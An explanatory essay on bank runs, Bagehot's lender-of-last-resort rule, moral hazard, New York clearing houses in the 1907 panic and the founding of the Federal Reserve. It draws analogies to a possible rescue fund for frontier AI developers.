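# The Federal Reserve's elastic currency, and whether a lender of last resort for AI developers would create the same moral hazard

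## Runs, rescues and moral hazard

A lender of last resort lends to firms in a panic when private lenders will not. In the United States, that lender is the Federal Reserve, the central bank that Congress created in 1913. The Federal Reserve Act gave the country an elastic currency, meaning money whose quantity rises when the public wants more cash and falls when the need passes. It also set up the discount window, a standing facility where banks can borrow against collateral. Long before 1913, economists worried that bankers who expect a rescue have less reason to be careful. They call this problem moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss.

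If a company building the most advanced AI ran short of money or did serious damage, a shared fund or a government promise might keep it going. The usual objection is that the promise of support might also make the company and its rivals less careful beforehand. How far the experience of banking applies to AI developers depends on why banks fail and what a rescuer does for them.

### A run on a small bank

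Take an invented bank with 100 of assets.

| What the bank owns | | What the bank owes | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash | 10 | Deposits | 90 |
| Loans | 90 | Owners' stake | 10 |

The loans will bring in 90 if the bank waits for its borrowers to repay, but depositors can ask for their money on any day. Normally few of them do, and 10 in cash is enough. If a rumour leads them all to withdraw at once, the bank has to sell its loans quickly, for only 70 per cent of what they are worth. That raises 63, which with the cash makes 73. Depositors at the front of the queue are paid in full, and those holding the last 17 get nothing. A partial run can also leave the bank unable to repay everyone, because once withdrawals pass about 33, the loans it still holds are worth less than the deposits it still owes.

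Before the rumour, this bank was at worst illiquid, meaning that it couldn't pay the debts due now even though its assets were worth more than its debts. A bank is insolvent when its debts are worth more than its assets. This bank would be insolvent if its borrowers were only ever going to repay 70 of the 90, because it would then own 80 and owe 90 whether or not the rumour spread.

An outside lender can save the illiquid bank by advancing 80 in cash against its loans. The bank sells nothing, and the borrowers' repayments clear the debt. If the lender advances the same 80 to the insolvent bank, the depositors are all repaid in full, but the lender now has a claim of 80 on loans that will pay 70, so it bears the loss of 10.

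This distinction is harder to apply than it sounds. Danielsson (2026), in *Bailouts*, a set of lectures from the London School of Economics, describes the usual case, in which a bank that everyone considered solid can no longer raise cash on assets everyone considered safe. Either the market is panicking or it has noticed a real problem. Danielsson thinks authorities often lean towards rescue because it can be impossible to tell which in real time. A run that goes on long enough also turns an illiquid bank into an insolvent one, as the arithmetic above shows.

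*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard explanation of why people run on a sound bank. In its model, each person starts with one unit to invest in a project that returns R units, more than one, if left until the end, but only the original unit if stopped halfway. At the halfway point, some people find that they need their money immediately. Nobody else can verify who needs it, so no ordinary insurance contract can cover them. A bank can help by pooling everyone's money and promising r, a little more than one, to whoever withdraws early. It pays people in the order they arrive until it runs out. If a fraction f of depositors withdraws early, those who wait share what is left, and each receives R(1 − rf)/(1 − f).

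Suppose there are 100 depositors, R is 2, r is 1.2, and 25 people need their money early (these numbers are illustrative, not the paper's). If only those 25 withdraw, each person who waits receives about 1.87. That is more than 1.2, so the patient depositors wait, as everyone expected. But suppose everyone expects everyone else to withdraw. Paying 1.2 to 100 people takes 120, and stopping every project raises only 100, so about the first 83 people in the queue get their 1.2 and the rest get almost nothing. The patient depositors therefore withdraw too, and the expectation again comes true. In this example, a patient depositor should withdraw if they expect more than two-thirds of depositors to do so.

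Both outcomes are equilibria, situations in which nobody gains by acting differently given what the others do. Almost anything can tip depositors from one to the other. Diamond and Dybvig mention a bad earnings report, a run at some other bank and even sunspots. Whatever the trigger, a run does real damage because it stops productive projects halfway. The bank could prevent runs by promising only one unit to early withdrawers, but its customers would then do just as well holding the projects themselves.

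A bank can prevent a run by announcing that it will stop paying out after, say, 40 withdrawals. Patient depositors then know that enough will remain for them, so they have no reason to run. This works perfectly only when the bank knows how many people will need cash. If it guesses too low, some of those people won't be able to withdraw. A government guarantee does better in the model because the government can count the withdrawals before setting the tax. If depositors believe the guarantee and know how many people will need cash, the guarantee costs nothing because nobody runs.

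That last result is limited because, as Diamond and Dybvig acknowledge, projects in their model carry no risk, so the bank has no opportunity to be reckless. When projects are risky, a lender that must always rescue banks gives them a reason to gamble. This holds even if it rescues them only when many fail together, because they will then all take the same gamble. If the lender is free to refuse, depositors have to guess whether it will help, and they may run if they expect it to refuse.

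### Bagehot's rule

People were already looking for a way between those two dangers in 1802, when the banker and member of Parliament Henry Thornton published his book on paper credit. *An Enquiry into the Nature and Effects of the Paper Credit* described how the failure of one English country bank set off runs on neighbouring banks, and how a panic forced prudent and solvent people to stop paying their debts. Only the Bank of England, which held the country's gold reserve, could supply what the public wanted.

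Thornton warned that if the Bank relieved everyone whose rashness had got them into distress, it "might encourage their improvidence". Humphrey's *Lender of Last Resort* quotes the passage and credits him with the first statement of the moral hazard problem as it applies to such a lender. Thornton wanted help to come neither so quickly and generously that the careless escape the consequences, nor so slowly that everyone else suffers with them. He also expected every large firm in trouble to argue that rescuing it was in the general interest, however badly its owners had run it.

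Thornton also argued, less famously, that when a panic ruins careful and careless traders together, people start to see failure as an accident rather than a fault, which weakens a check on speculation. So a decision not to intervene can also encourage carelessness.

Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, gave the doctrine of the lender of last resort its lasting form in *Lombard Street* (1873). He stated two rules, which later writers usually split into three. In a panic, the lender should lend freely, against good collateral (property it may keep if the borrower does not repay), and at a high rate of interest.

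A lender of last resort lends freely to stop the fear that drives a run. Bagehot wrote that if the Bank of England turns away one person with good security, the news will be everywhere in half an hour and will frighten everyone else. A lender that makes large advances and then stops has therefore spent its reserve without calming the panic.

Requiring good collateral protects the lender from losses and separates illiquid borrowers from insolvent ones without a bank audit in the middle of a panic. Bagehot was content for the lender to refuse "unsound" borrowers, because he thought they were few and their failure was unlikely to make the panic worse. Deciding which collateral is good is difficult because nothing sells well in a panic. A lender that went by panic prices would turn away sound borrowers too. The economist Perry Mehrling describes good collateral as "security that would be good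 in normal times". Bagehot complained that the Bank of England accepted too narrow a range of securities and would probably refuse railway debentures, which he considered safer than the debt of British India.

The high rate deters people who don't need the money from borrowing just in case and draining the reserve. Bagehot called it "a heavy fine on unreasonable timidity". Humphrey adds that the high rate makes banks try every other source of funds first and repay as soon as the panic ends, and this effect matters more for moral hazard.

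The panic of 1866 illustrates the rule's drawbacks. Overend, Gurney was the largest discount house in London, a wholesale dealer in short-term commercial debt. According to Danielsson, it had moved into long-dated and speculative lending, much of it linked to shipping and railways, and had sold shares to the public while hiding large bad debts. The Bank of England refused to save it. The refusal left the firm's owners to face the consequences of its risky lending, but it also set off a general panic, which the Bank then had to stop by lending to almost everybody else. Bagehot reports that the Bank began with a reserve of about £5.8 million, advanced £13 million of new money within days, and needed the government's help to carry on.

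Thomson Hankey, a director of the Bank of England, thought the doctrine harmful. He argued that if bankers could count on the Bank in a crisis, they would tie up their own money and keep too little cash. Bagehot replied that the country had only one real reserve, whatever anyone thought of the arrangement, and that somebody had to lend from it. His reply is hard to dispute as a point about what to do during a panic, but his own figures tend to support Hankey about what happens between panics. A one-third cash reserve, which Hankey considered prudent, would have come to £30 million for London's joint-stock banks, while all the private deposits at the Bank of England came to £18 million. The banks were already relying on the Bank, although it had never formally promised them anything.

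Danielsson observes that in practice, political pressure and fear for the whole system tend to make rescuers relax both the high rate and the insistence on good collateral, the two parts of the rule that restrain moral hazard.

### Moral hazard in numbers

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A firm borrows 100 and its owners put in nothing. They can choose a safe project, which always returns 110, or a risky one, which returns 150 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. The risky project returns less on average, 105 (0.7 × 150). If it fails, the owners lose nothing and the lenders lose their money. For simplicity, lenders charge only enough interest to cover the risk.

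Lenders who can see which project the owners have chosen will ask for 100 back from the safe one and 142.9 from the risky one, because 0.7 × 142.9 is 100. The owners then expect 10 from the safe project and 0.7 × (150 − 142.9), or 5, from the risky one, so they choose the safe project even if no one forbids the risky one.

If someone guarantees the debt, the lenders no longer care what the firm does, and they accept 100 whichever project it chooses. The safe project still gives the owners 10, but the risky one gives them an expected 0.7 × 50, or 35. Switching to the risky project therefore gains the owners 25 and costs the guarantor an expected 30. The difference of 5 is the value lost by choosing the worse project.

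Owners usually also stand to lose what economists call franchise value, V, which is what the firm's future profits are worth to them if it survives. If the owners lose the firm when it fails, the safe project is worth 10 + V to them and the risky one 35 + 0.7V. They prefer the safe project only when 0.3V exceeds 25, so V must be more than about 83, over eight times the 10 that the firm makes on a good safe project. If a rescue also leaves the owners in possession, they keep V whether or not the project fails, and no franchise value is large enough to make them choose the safe one.

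| Who bears the loss | Owners expect from the safe project | Owners expect from the risky project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lenders, who see the risk | 10 | 5 |
| A guarantor | 10 | 35 |
| A guarantor, and owners lose the firm if it fails | 10 + V | 35 + 0.7V |
| A guarantor, and owners keep the firm if it fails | 10 + V | 35 + V |

The first row assumes that lenders can see which project the owners choose. If they can't, they have to assume the owners will choose the risky one, and charge 142.9 whichever project it is. The safe project then leaves the owners nothing, so they gamble even without a guarantee. A guarantee makes this existing temptation worse, and how much worse has to be measured. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, for instance, tested whether competition had eroded the value of bank charters and so pushed insured banks into taking more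 risk.

Franchise value can also lead to the opposite conclusion, as it does in *Bank bailouts* (Cordella and Levy Yeyati, 2003). In the 1999 version, which first circulated at the International Monetary Fund, the central bank commits in advance to rescue banks only in certain circumstances, such as a bad shock to the whole economy. The commitment makes survival more valuable to a bank, and this "value effect" more than outweighs the moral hazard.

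The invented firm shows how this is possible, though the numbers are again not the paper's. Suppose that every year an outside shock has a one-in-five chance of destroying the firm, whatever its owners do. If they play safe, they can expect four more good years on average, so V is about 40. That is well below 83, so they gamble. If they gambled every year, V would be nearer 64, which is still too low. Suppose a rescuer then promises to absorb half of those shocks and nothing else. The yearly chance that a shock destroys the firm falls to one in ten, and the expected number of good years rises to nine. V rises to 90, which is above 83, so the owners play safe.

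This argument depends on the condition "and nothing else". If the rescuer also pays when the owners' own gamble fails, the firm is back in the bottom row of the table. So the rescuer must tell bad luck from bad management, often during a crisis, and stick to that distinction even when a large firm pleads for help. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, reach a related conclusion about contagion. A bank has less incentive to be prudent if other banks' failures could bring it down, and protecting it from those failures can restore that incentive. They find that this matters most when contagion is likely and the rescued bank profits little from the rescue. On their account, the best policy may be to keep rescues available but limit how much the rescued bank gains from them.

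### Two ways an AI lab can fail

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that develops the most capable AI models. It has no depositors, but it has lenders, investors and suppliers who expect payment.

A lab can fail by running out of money, which is close to the banking case. Diamond and Dybvig point out that any firm with slow-maturing assets and very short-term debt can suffer something like a run, in which each lender refuses to renew a loan because it expects the others to refuse, even though the firm would be solvent if they all renewed. A lender of last resort could in principle help such a lab, but it would need collateral with a known value in normal times, and a half-trained model probably has no such value.

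A lab can also fail by causing harm to others, through an accident with its systems or someone's misuse of them. An emergency loan does not undo that harm. In the example above, lenders who saw the risk charged for it, which was enough to keep the owners on the safe project. The people a lab might injure are not its lenders and cannot charge it for the risk in advance. Its owners can generally lose no more than their stake in the company, so other people bear part of a large enough loss even if no one has promised a rescue. A lab facing enormous damages claims is also short of cash, and a rescuer that treats it as merely illiquid may end up paying for the harm.

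## Bank clearing houses and the Panic of 1907

The United States had no central bank between 1836 and 1913. During bank runs, the big-city banks lent to one another through their clearing houses, the associations that settled cheques between them. Members competed for the same customers but shared the loss if one of them could not repay, much as AI labs with a shared fund would.

### Why cash ran short every autumn

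The National Banking Acts of 1863 and 1864 created federally chartered national banks and let them issue paper money. To issue notes, a bank had to buy US government bonds and deposit them with the Treasury, so the supply of notes depended on the bond market and little on the public's demand for cash. Humpage (2023), in *On the Origins of the Federal Reserve System and Its Structure*, explains that from the late 1870s the bonds often traded well above face value. A bank could then make more money by recalling its notes and selling the bonds. Other kinds of money were no more flexible. Congress had fixed the stock of Civil War greenbacks in 1878 and stopped buying silver in 1893, and gold took about a week to arrive from Europe.

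Demand for cash rose from August to November, when farmers and merchants drew notes and coin from country banks to pay for harvesting crops and shipping them east. The law required these banks to hold reserves of 15 per cent of deposits but let them place 60 per cent of those reserves with banks in larger cities. Much of that money ended up in New York, where several large banks paid interest on it.

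A country bank with $100 of deposits might keep $6 in its vault and $9 in New York. The New York bank treats the $9 as a deposit, holds the legal minimum of a quarter ($2.25) in cash, and lends the other $6.75 to stockbrokers, with the right to demand repayment on any day. The country bank's $15 of reserves therefore amounts to $8.25 of cash. When the country bank asks for its $9 back in October, the New York bank has to call in loans from brokers.

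In an ordinary autumn this made money tight and raised interest rates. In a panic, country banks all over the United States asked for their money at once, and most asked the same few banks. Just before the panic of 1873, seven New York banks held 70 to 80 per cent of the balances that banks kept with one another. The system also grew more fragile, as deposits rose from a little over four times the cash in bank vaults in 1879 to nearly nine times in 1907.

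### How a loan certificate worked

In normal times, New York's banks brought the cheques they had received to the clearing house each morning, and each bank paid or collected only the difference between what it owed and what the others owed it. In a panic, banks needed their cash to pay depositors, so they could settle these differences with clearing house loan certificates instead. Gorton and Tallman (2016), in *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?*, reconstruct the procedure from the New York Clearing House's minutes and from newspapers.

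Suppose Bank A owes Bank B $75,000 at the morning settlement (the sums are invented, but the terms are New York's). The members first vote that the emergency justifies issuing certificates. Bank A then takes $100,000 of merchants' short-term debts to a loan committee of fellow bankers. The committee lends no more than 75 per cent of the market value of most collateral, so Bank A receives $75,000 in certificates. It hands them to Bank B and keeps its $75,000 of cash for its depositors. Bank B has to accept them. When Chemical National refused in 1873, the Clearing House suspended it for three months.

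Bank A pays interest to whichever bank holds the certificates. At 6 per cent a year, it pays $750 for sixty days. Bank A gets its collateral back when it redeems the certificates. If it fails instead and the collateral sells for only $55,000, the surviving members cover the missing $20,000 in proportion to their capital and accumulated profits. A member with a tenth of the total pays $2,000. Bank B pays only its proportional share, even though it accepted the certificates. No one except Bank A's own creditors and owners loses money unless the collateral loses more than a quarter of its value.

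Gorton and Tallman see Bagehot's rule in this. The collateral fits well, but the high rate is more doubtful. According to Yale New Bagehot's *United States*, a case study of the 1873 panic, the Clearing House charged 7 per cent that year, about what merchants had been paying for short-term credit over the summer. By October the market rate had reached 17 per cent, so in the worst weeks a member could borrow from its rivals at a far lower rate than merchants paid in the market. The discount on collateral added to the cost, and 7 per cent became unattractive once market rates fell, which encouraged banks to repay. But the rate can't have deterred many banks during the panic itself, and the members relied more on watching one another.

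### What members gave up

A bank that wanted to join had to let the other members examine its books, and they could examine them again whenever they had doubts. The Clearing House could also demand extra collateral or expel a member, and the public would take expulsion as a sign that the bank was unsafe. Members had reason to be thorough, since any of them could end a day with a rival owing it a large sum. They could also see things that government examiners missed. One clearing house examiner pointed out in 1908 that a firm might borrow from several banks at once, with each loan looking safe to the bank that made it.

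The members mostly kept what they learned to themselves. In November 1881, after rumours about the Tradesmen's National Bank, a committee examined it and told the newspapers that it was "entirely sound". According to the minutes, five days later the committee privately told the bank's officers that many of its assets were weak, that its loans to its own officers were imprudent, and that disaster would follow unless they changed their ways. This supervision was probably tougher than the government's, but it left depositors relying on public assurances from people whose own money was at risk if depositors panicked.

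Normally each member had to publish its main figures every week. In a panic the Clearing House stopped this and published only the totals for all its members, so that depositors could not pick out the weakest bank, run on it and then move on to the next. It also kept secret which banks had borrowed. In 1873 members still had to give the manager a statement every day before business opened, so during the panic a bank's rivals knew more about it than usual.

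Members of the New York Clearing House gave up the most control over their reserves in 1873, when it pooled their cash and could move it from strong banks to weak ones. The banks that most needed the cash were large ones that had attracted country banks' reserves by paying interest. More cautious banks, which paid none, agreed to the pool because they expected such interest to be banned once the panic was over. No ban followed, and New York never pooled reserves again because the cautious banks refused. This is one of the clearest cases of moral hazard in the clearing houses' history, because the banks that had taken the risk got through the panic on their rivals' cash and kept paying interest afterwards.

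### The Panic of 1907

By 1907 a large part of New York's banking business lay outside the Clearing House's protection. Trust companies, like banks, took deposits that customers could withdraw on demand, but they held less cash. Their cash was around 5 per cent of deposits, against 25 per cent for national banks, according to Moen and Tallman's *The Panic of 1907*. By 1903 the city's trusts were as large as its national banks. Humpage writes that the Clearing House barred trusts from membership, whereas Gorton and Tallman cite evidence that it offered membership in 1903 and the trusts did not apply. That year it also told trusts that cleared their cheques through a member to hold more reserves. Most of them stopped clearing that way, so they could still hold little cash but did not have the Clearing House's protection.

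On 16 October 1907 two speculators, Augustus Heinze and Charles Morse, failed to corner the shares of a copper company. Depositors ran on the banks connected with them. The Clearing House examined those banks that were its members, announced that they were solvent and lent to them. In return it forced out Heinze and Morse and asked every director of the Mercantile National Bank to resign. Those runs soon died down.

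The president of the Knickerbocker Trust Company, one of the largest trusts in the city, was an associate of Morse. On 21 October the National Bank of Commerce, which had been covering Knickerbocker's withdrawals, asked the Clearing House for a loan on its behalf. The Clearing House refused because it reserved its resources for members. The financier J. P. Morgan sent a young banker, Benjamin Strong, to examine Knickerbocker's books. Strong couldn't tell in the time available whether the trust was solvent, and Morgan also refused to help. The next day depositors withdrew nearly $8 million, and Knickerbocker closed. It reopened in March 1908, which Humpage takes as a sign that it had probably been illiquid rather than insolvent. But it needed $2.4 million of new capital first, so Strong's uncertainty looks reasonable even in hindsight.

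Runs then spread to other trusts. Frydman and Hilt's *The Panic of 1907* finds that people ran partly because they wrongly feared their trust was involved in the scandal. Depositors withdrew about $13 million from the Trust Company of America in one day and another $9 million on 24 October. Brokers depended on loans from trusts to buy shares, so the trouble reached the stock exchange at once. The annual rate on overnight loans to brokers jumped from 9.5 per cent to 70 per cent on the day Knickerbocker closed, and to 100 per cent two days later.

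Morgan changed his mind and organised a pool of $25 million for the trusts, then others for the stock exchange and the city government. Humpage puts the total at $100 million. When a brokerage firm could not repay loans secured on shares in the Tennessee Coal and Iron Company, Morgan arranged for US Steel to buy the company, after obtaining President Theodore Roosevelt's assurance that there would be no antitrust case. The deal saved the broker's lenders and also removed one of US Steel's competitors.

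The Clearing House finally authorised loan certificates on 26 October, and its banks restricted cash withdrawals the same day. During the panic it issued $101 million of certificates against $151.7 million of collateral, an average discount of about a third. People who wanted notes or coin had to buy them from dealers, paying with cheques that a bank had certified but would not cash. Gorton and Tallman find that $1 in cash cost as much as $1.05 in cheques, while Humpage gives a maximum premium of 4 per cent.

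That premium drew in gold. A pound sterling bought about $4.87 worth of gold, and with cash at a 4 per cent premium, an importer could exchange that gold in New York for $5.06 in cheques. About $96 million of gold came in during late 1907 and early 1908. The premium disappeared, and the banks resumed full cash payments in early January. The panic had already damaged the economy by then, and Moen and Tallman report that industrial output fell 17 per cent in 1908 and real national output 12 per cent.

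### The case against the Clearing House

Humpage calls the Clearing House's response to the panic "slow, discriminative, and insufficient".

The charge of slowness is the easiest to support, because the members had acted faster before. In May 1884, when the Metropolitan National Bank could not pay what it owed, they voted to issue certificates the same day. In November 1890, when three members were in trouble, they issued $16.65 million of certificates, according to Yale New Bagehot's *Broad-Based Emergency Liquidity*. Banks did not generally stop paying cash in either year. These problems were narrower than those of 1907, so luck may explain part of the better outcome. Still, the Metropolitan lost more than four-fifths of its deposits in about five weeks, and no other member had to close as a result. It wound itself up that November, long after the danger had passed.

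The certificates were also safe for the members who guaranteed them. The president of the Clearing House said in 1908 that it had issued $260 million in certificates on nine occasions without losing a dollar. Gorton and Tallman count about five failures of member banks across the five panics from 1873 to 1907, excluding some ambiguous cases.

The certificates were not enough to prevent restrictions on cash in 1873, 1893 or 1907. Moen and Tallman's *Close but Not a Central Bank* (2013) agrees with critics who thought the amounts were too small to make much difference. A bank had to ask for certificates and pledge collateral, and the Clearing House could not create money of its own as a central bank can. Some historians think that banks could have avoided restricting cash in 1907 by pooling their reserves, but after 1873 the cautious banks had good reason to refuse to pool theirs.

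Humpage's criticism is strongest on discrimination against the trusts, and it applies to the years before 1907 as much as to the week of the panic. The members could fairly say that the trusts had chosen to hold a fifth as much cash, and that lending to Knickerbocker would have given it the benefits of membership without the costs. But refusing did not keep the members safe, because the trusts withdrew their deposits from Clearing House banks to pay their own customers, and both kinds of firm lent to the same brokers. Between August and December the trusts lost more than 36 per cent of their deposits, while deposits at the city's national banks rose, although part of that gap must reflect the trusts' continued cash payments. Chicago's clearing house had not treated its trusts this way. The New York members needed to insist on reserves and inspection earlier, because once Knickerbocker asked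 for help they could only choose between rewarding low reserves and risking a general run.

### The Aldrich-Vreeland Act

Congress first passed a temporary measure, the Aldrich-Vreeland Act of May 1908. It allowed national banks to form local associations, under the Treasury Secretary's control, solely to issue emergency currency. A bank could back these notes with short-term business debts, municipal bonds or other securities it already held, so it no longer needed government bonds to issue more money. The public could also spend the notes, unlike New York's loan certificates, which passed only between banks.

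The act capped the total at $500 million and taxed the notes so that banks would withdraw them. The annual rate was 5 per cent in the first month and rose by one percentage point each month to a maximum of 10. A bank that kept $100,000 of notes in circulation for six months would have paid $3,750. The rising rate was a better way to make banks repay promptly than the flat rate the clearing houses had charged.

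Banks used the emergency currency only once, in the crisis after war broke out in Europe in 1914, before the Federal Reserve had opened. *Liquidity Provision during the Crisis of 1914* reports that historians credit the currency with preventing something far worse, and adds that loan certificates may still have been important in New York City. This is a good result, but it comes from a single crisis, and the act did not last long enough to show whether banks would have held less cash because they could count on the currency.

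### Private insurance and central bank support

In *When is Less More?*, Acharya, Rajan and Shu (2025) model what happens to private arrangements when a central bank offers similar help. In their model, banks fund long-term projects partly with deposits, which are cheap because customers value their safety. In a run, the banks have to sell projects at a low price. A bank with more projects to sell can back more deposits, so it invests too much, ignoring that its sales will lower the price for every other bank.

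Private insurance, in which investors promise a bank cash in a crisis in return for a fee in good times, lets the bank back its deposits without investing too much. The bank may still have to sell some projects cheaply, but the overall outcome is efficient. If a central bank also rescues banks in a crisis and asks for nothing back, banks that have invested more get more help, so banks again invest too much and buy less insurance. If rescues cost the central bank little enough, private insurance can disappear.

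Charging for the help reduces the problem, but a price that only covers the central bank's costs is still too low. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a crisis, in which projects would sell for 80 cents on the dollar (the 80 cents is invented). A central bank that promises $1 in a crisis breaks even if it collects about 5.3 cents whenever there is no crisis. A private investor would want about 6.6 cents to make the same promise, because in a crisis the investor could instead spend the $1 on projects worth $1.25. Only the higher price removes the incentive to overinvest. A central bank that charged it would make steady profits from the banks it protected, and Acharya and colleagues expect political pressure to push the price down.

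They do not conclude that central banks usually do harm. In their main example, even underpriced support leaves society better off when deposits are only slightly cheaper than other funding. Their private insurers, unlike the members of a clearing house, are investors outside the banks. The historical examples are mostly shareholders who had to pay in extra money if their bank failed. In a clearing house, the banks that guaranteed a loan certificate faced the same panic as the bank that borrowed it, and in 1907 they needed gold from abroad before they could pay out cash freely again.

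## The Federal Reserve Act of 1913

The full title of the *Federal Reserve Act* (1913) includes the words "to furnish an elastic currency", and its makers expected such a currency to prevent panics.

These reformers started from what banks had done in 1907. Abram Andrew was secretary of the National Monetary Commission, which Congress set up in 1908 to study banking reform. The Minneapolis Fed's *Born of a Panic* (1988) reprints his description of two-thirds of the country's banks entering "an internecine struggle to obtain cash", hoarding what they had and refusing to lend. Each bank was protecting itself, but together they brought trade to a standstill. Reformers who saw the problem this way wanted banks to feel safe holding less cash.

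### From Aldrich's plan to Wilson's

Paul Warburg, a German-born partner in the New York firm Kuhn Loeb, supplied much of the design. *The Promise and Performance of the Federal Reserve* (Bordo and Wheelock, 2013) describes how he presented Europe's discount markets as the model. In those markets, banks would trade a merchant's debt once another bank had guaranteed it, and the central bank supported the market. American banks relied instead on their loans to stockbrokers, which they could not all call in at once.

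In November 1910 Warburg and a few other bankers met Senator Nelson Aldrich at Jekyll Island, Georgia, to plan a central bank. Aldrich's bill proposed a National Reserve Association that would lend to banks against merchants' debts. The text in *Plan For Monetary Legislation Part 3* set one interest rate for the whole country and excluded debts "drawn for the purpose of carrying stocks". Congress did not pass the bill. Southern and western critics saw Aldrich as an agent of eastern money, and many country bankers agreed, although they stood to gain from the plan. Woodrow Wilson, who won the presidency in 1912, had already ruled out any scheme that put bankers in charge.

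Carter Glass, who chaired the House banking committee, and Senator Robert Owen kept much of Aldrich's lending system but changed who controlled it. They replaced the single association with regional Reserve Banks, eventually twelve, each owned by the member banks in its district. Member banks elected six of each Reserve Bank's nine directors, three of whom had to come from outside banking. The Federal Reserve Board in Washington appointed the remaining three directors and supervised the system. The Board consisted of two government officials and five members appointed by the President. Untermyer (1927), a lawyer writing in praise of Owen, credits Wilson with taking Owen's side on government control of the Board and with making the new notes debts of the government. The *New York Times* complained of "absolute political control over the business of banking". Wilson signed the Act on 23 December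 1913, and the Reserve Banks opened the following November.

### How a bank borrowed

Under Section 13, a member bank could in effect sell its customers' short-term debts to its Reserve Bank for cash. Bankers called this rediscounting because the member bank had already discounted the debts, or bought them for less than their face value. The debts had to arise from "actual commercial transactions" in farming, industry or trade and fall due within 90 days, or within six months for farm debts. Debts that financed holding or trading shares or bonds, other than US government bonds, did not qualify.

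Suppose a bank in a farming district holds $100,000 of merchants' notes due in 90 days, and its depositors want cash for the harvest. The Reserve Bank charges an illustrative 5 per cent a year.

1. The bank endorses the notes, which makes it liable if the merchants don't pay. The Reserve Bank deducts 90 days' interest, $1,250, and owes the bank $98,750.
2. The bank asks for currency. The Reserve Bank pledges the merchants' notes to the Federal Reserve agent, the Board's representative on the spot, and receives $98,750 of new Federal Reserve notes. It must also hold gold worth 40 per cent of them, $39,500.
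3. The bank pays the currency out to its depositors. They spend it, and over the next weeks shopkeepers deposit it in banks again.
4. When the 90 days are up, the merchants pay their $100,000 and the bank passes the money to the Reserve Bank.
5. The Reserve Bank returns $98,750 of currency to the agent, which cancels its debt for the notes and frees the gold. It keeps the other $1,250 as income.

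The country has had $98,750 of extra cash for about three months, and no bank had to buy government bonds first. The Reserve Bank loses money only if a merchant and the bank both fail to pay.

Section 16 made Federal Reserve notes debts of the United States, redeemable in gold at the Treasury. Each $100 of notes required at least $100 of merchants' debts and $40 of gold as backing. A later version of the section, in *National banking under the Federal Reserve System*, allowed gold that the Federal Reserve agent held as collateral to count towards the $40. The gold requirement limited the currency, since a Reserve Bank with $40 million of spare gold could issue at most $100 million of notes.

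The Board could relax even this limit. Section 11 allowed it to suspend any reserve requirement for 30 days, and then renew the suspension, provided that it taxed the shortfall. The Reserve Bank had to add the tax to the interest it charged. If its gold fell to 27.5 per cent of its notes, the tax would be at least 3 per cent a year, so a 5 per cent loan would cost at least 8 per cent. This was close to Bagehot's high rate, and it would have risen automatically as the reserve fell. Kemmerer (1922), an economist's guide to the new system, lists the power to suspend requirements among the sources of elasticity.

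The Act did not require a high rate in ordinary times. Under Section 14, each Reserve Bank set its own rates, subject to the Board's review, "with a view of accommodating commerce and business". If the bank in the example had charged its merchants 6 per cent, it could have rediscounted their notes the same day at 5 per cent, made $250, and lent the cash again. During the First World War, the Reserve Banks offered a special low rate on loans secured by government bonds, and banks borrowed heavily. Borrowing dropped when the Reserve Banks raised their rates sharply in 1920 and 1921.

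Section 14 also let a Reserve Bank put cash into the market without waiting for a member bank to ask. It could do this by buying government bonds, short-term municipal debt and bills that a bank had guaranteed, at home or abroad.

### The real bills doctrine

The preference for merchants' debts came from the real bills doctrine, the belief that lending only against short-term trade credit keeps the money supply in line with what trade needs. When trade grows, merchants borrow more to buy goods, and banks turn their debts into money. When the goods are sold, the merchants repay and the money disappears. Bordo and Wheelock name J. Laurence Laughlin, an economist at the University of Chicago, as a strong proponent. He argued that a currency based on such debts could never be too large or too small.

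The doctrine fails to limit credit because merchants borrow in dollars, and the dollar value of their goods depends on prices. Suppose merchants hold 1,000 bales of cotton worth $50 each and borrow $50,000 against them. If the new money helps to push the price to $60, the same bales will support $60,000 of borrowing, which can push the price up again. This can happen even when every loan is sound and every banker follows the rules. The doctrine also fails because, as Thornton pointed out in 1802, several traders in turn may buy the same goods on credit, each creating a new debt. The Act's gold requirement was the firmer limit on credit.

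The doctrine also restricts what a bank can pledge, but not how it spends the cash. A bank with merchants' notes in its vault could rediscount them and lend the proceeds to stockbrokers. A fund that lent to an AI lab only for safety work would have the same problem, because the lab could shift its own safety money to something else.

The doctrine is a poor guide in a panic. Sales fall and merchants borrow less, so banks have fewer eligible debts just when their depositors want more cash. A sound bank that has put its money into mortgages or railway bonds may have nothing to offer, whereas Bagehot would have lent against anything that was good security in normal times. A central banker who believes the doctrine may also see merchants borrowing less in a slump and conclude that business has all the money it needs.

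Miron (1988), in *The Founding of the Fed and the Destabilization of the Post-1914 Economy*, objects more broadly that a central bank that holds interest rates steady by lending whatever businesses ask for will lend more in a boom and less in a slump, making both worse. He finds that yearly growth in national output varied more after the Federal Reserve was founded, with its standard deviation rising from 3.2 percentage points in 1891–1914 to 4.3 in 1919–28. He blames the Federal Reserve, which on three occasions also did the opposite and restrained credit to stop speculation. The comparison leaves out the war years and the Depression, but the sharp recession of 1921 accounts for most of the increase, so the comparison is weak evidence about the doctrine in general.

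### What restrained the borrowers

The strongest restraint was probably the endorsement, which left a member bank liable for any bad debt it rediscounted. The bank could not pass its ordinary lending losses to the Reserve Bank unless it failed. The debts it rediscounted from any one merchant could generally total no more than a tenth of its capital and accumulated profits, which stopped it from pledging too many notes from a single favoured customer. Section 23 also kept an older rule that made shareholders in a failed national bank liable for up to the face value of their shares, on top of what they had invested.

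A Reserve Bank could also refuse to lend. Section 4 required its directors to make such loans as "may be safely and reasonably made", with regard to the needs of other members, and Section 16 allowed the Board to refuse to supply it with notes. A bank that cannot be sure of a loan has a reason to keep some cash of its own, though uncertainty about a rescue can also make depositors run. *Furnishing an "Elastic Currency"* (Carlson and Wheelock, 2018) reports that, in practice, each Reserve Bank in the 1920s announced its rates and bought the paper that members offered at those rates. Members could reasonably have come to see loans against eligible paper as routine.

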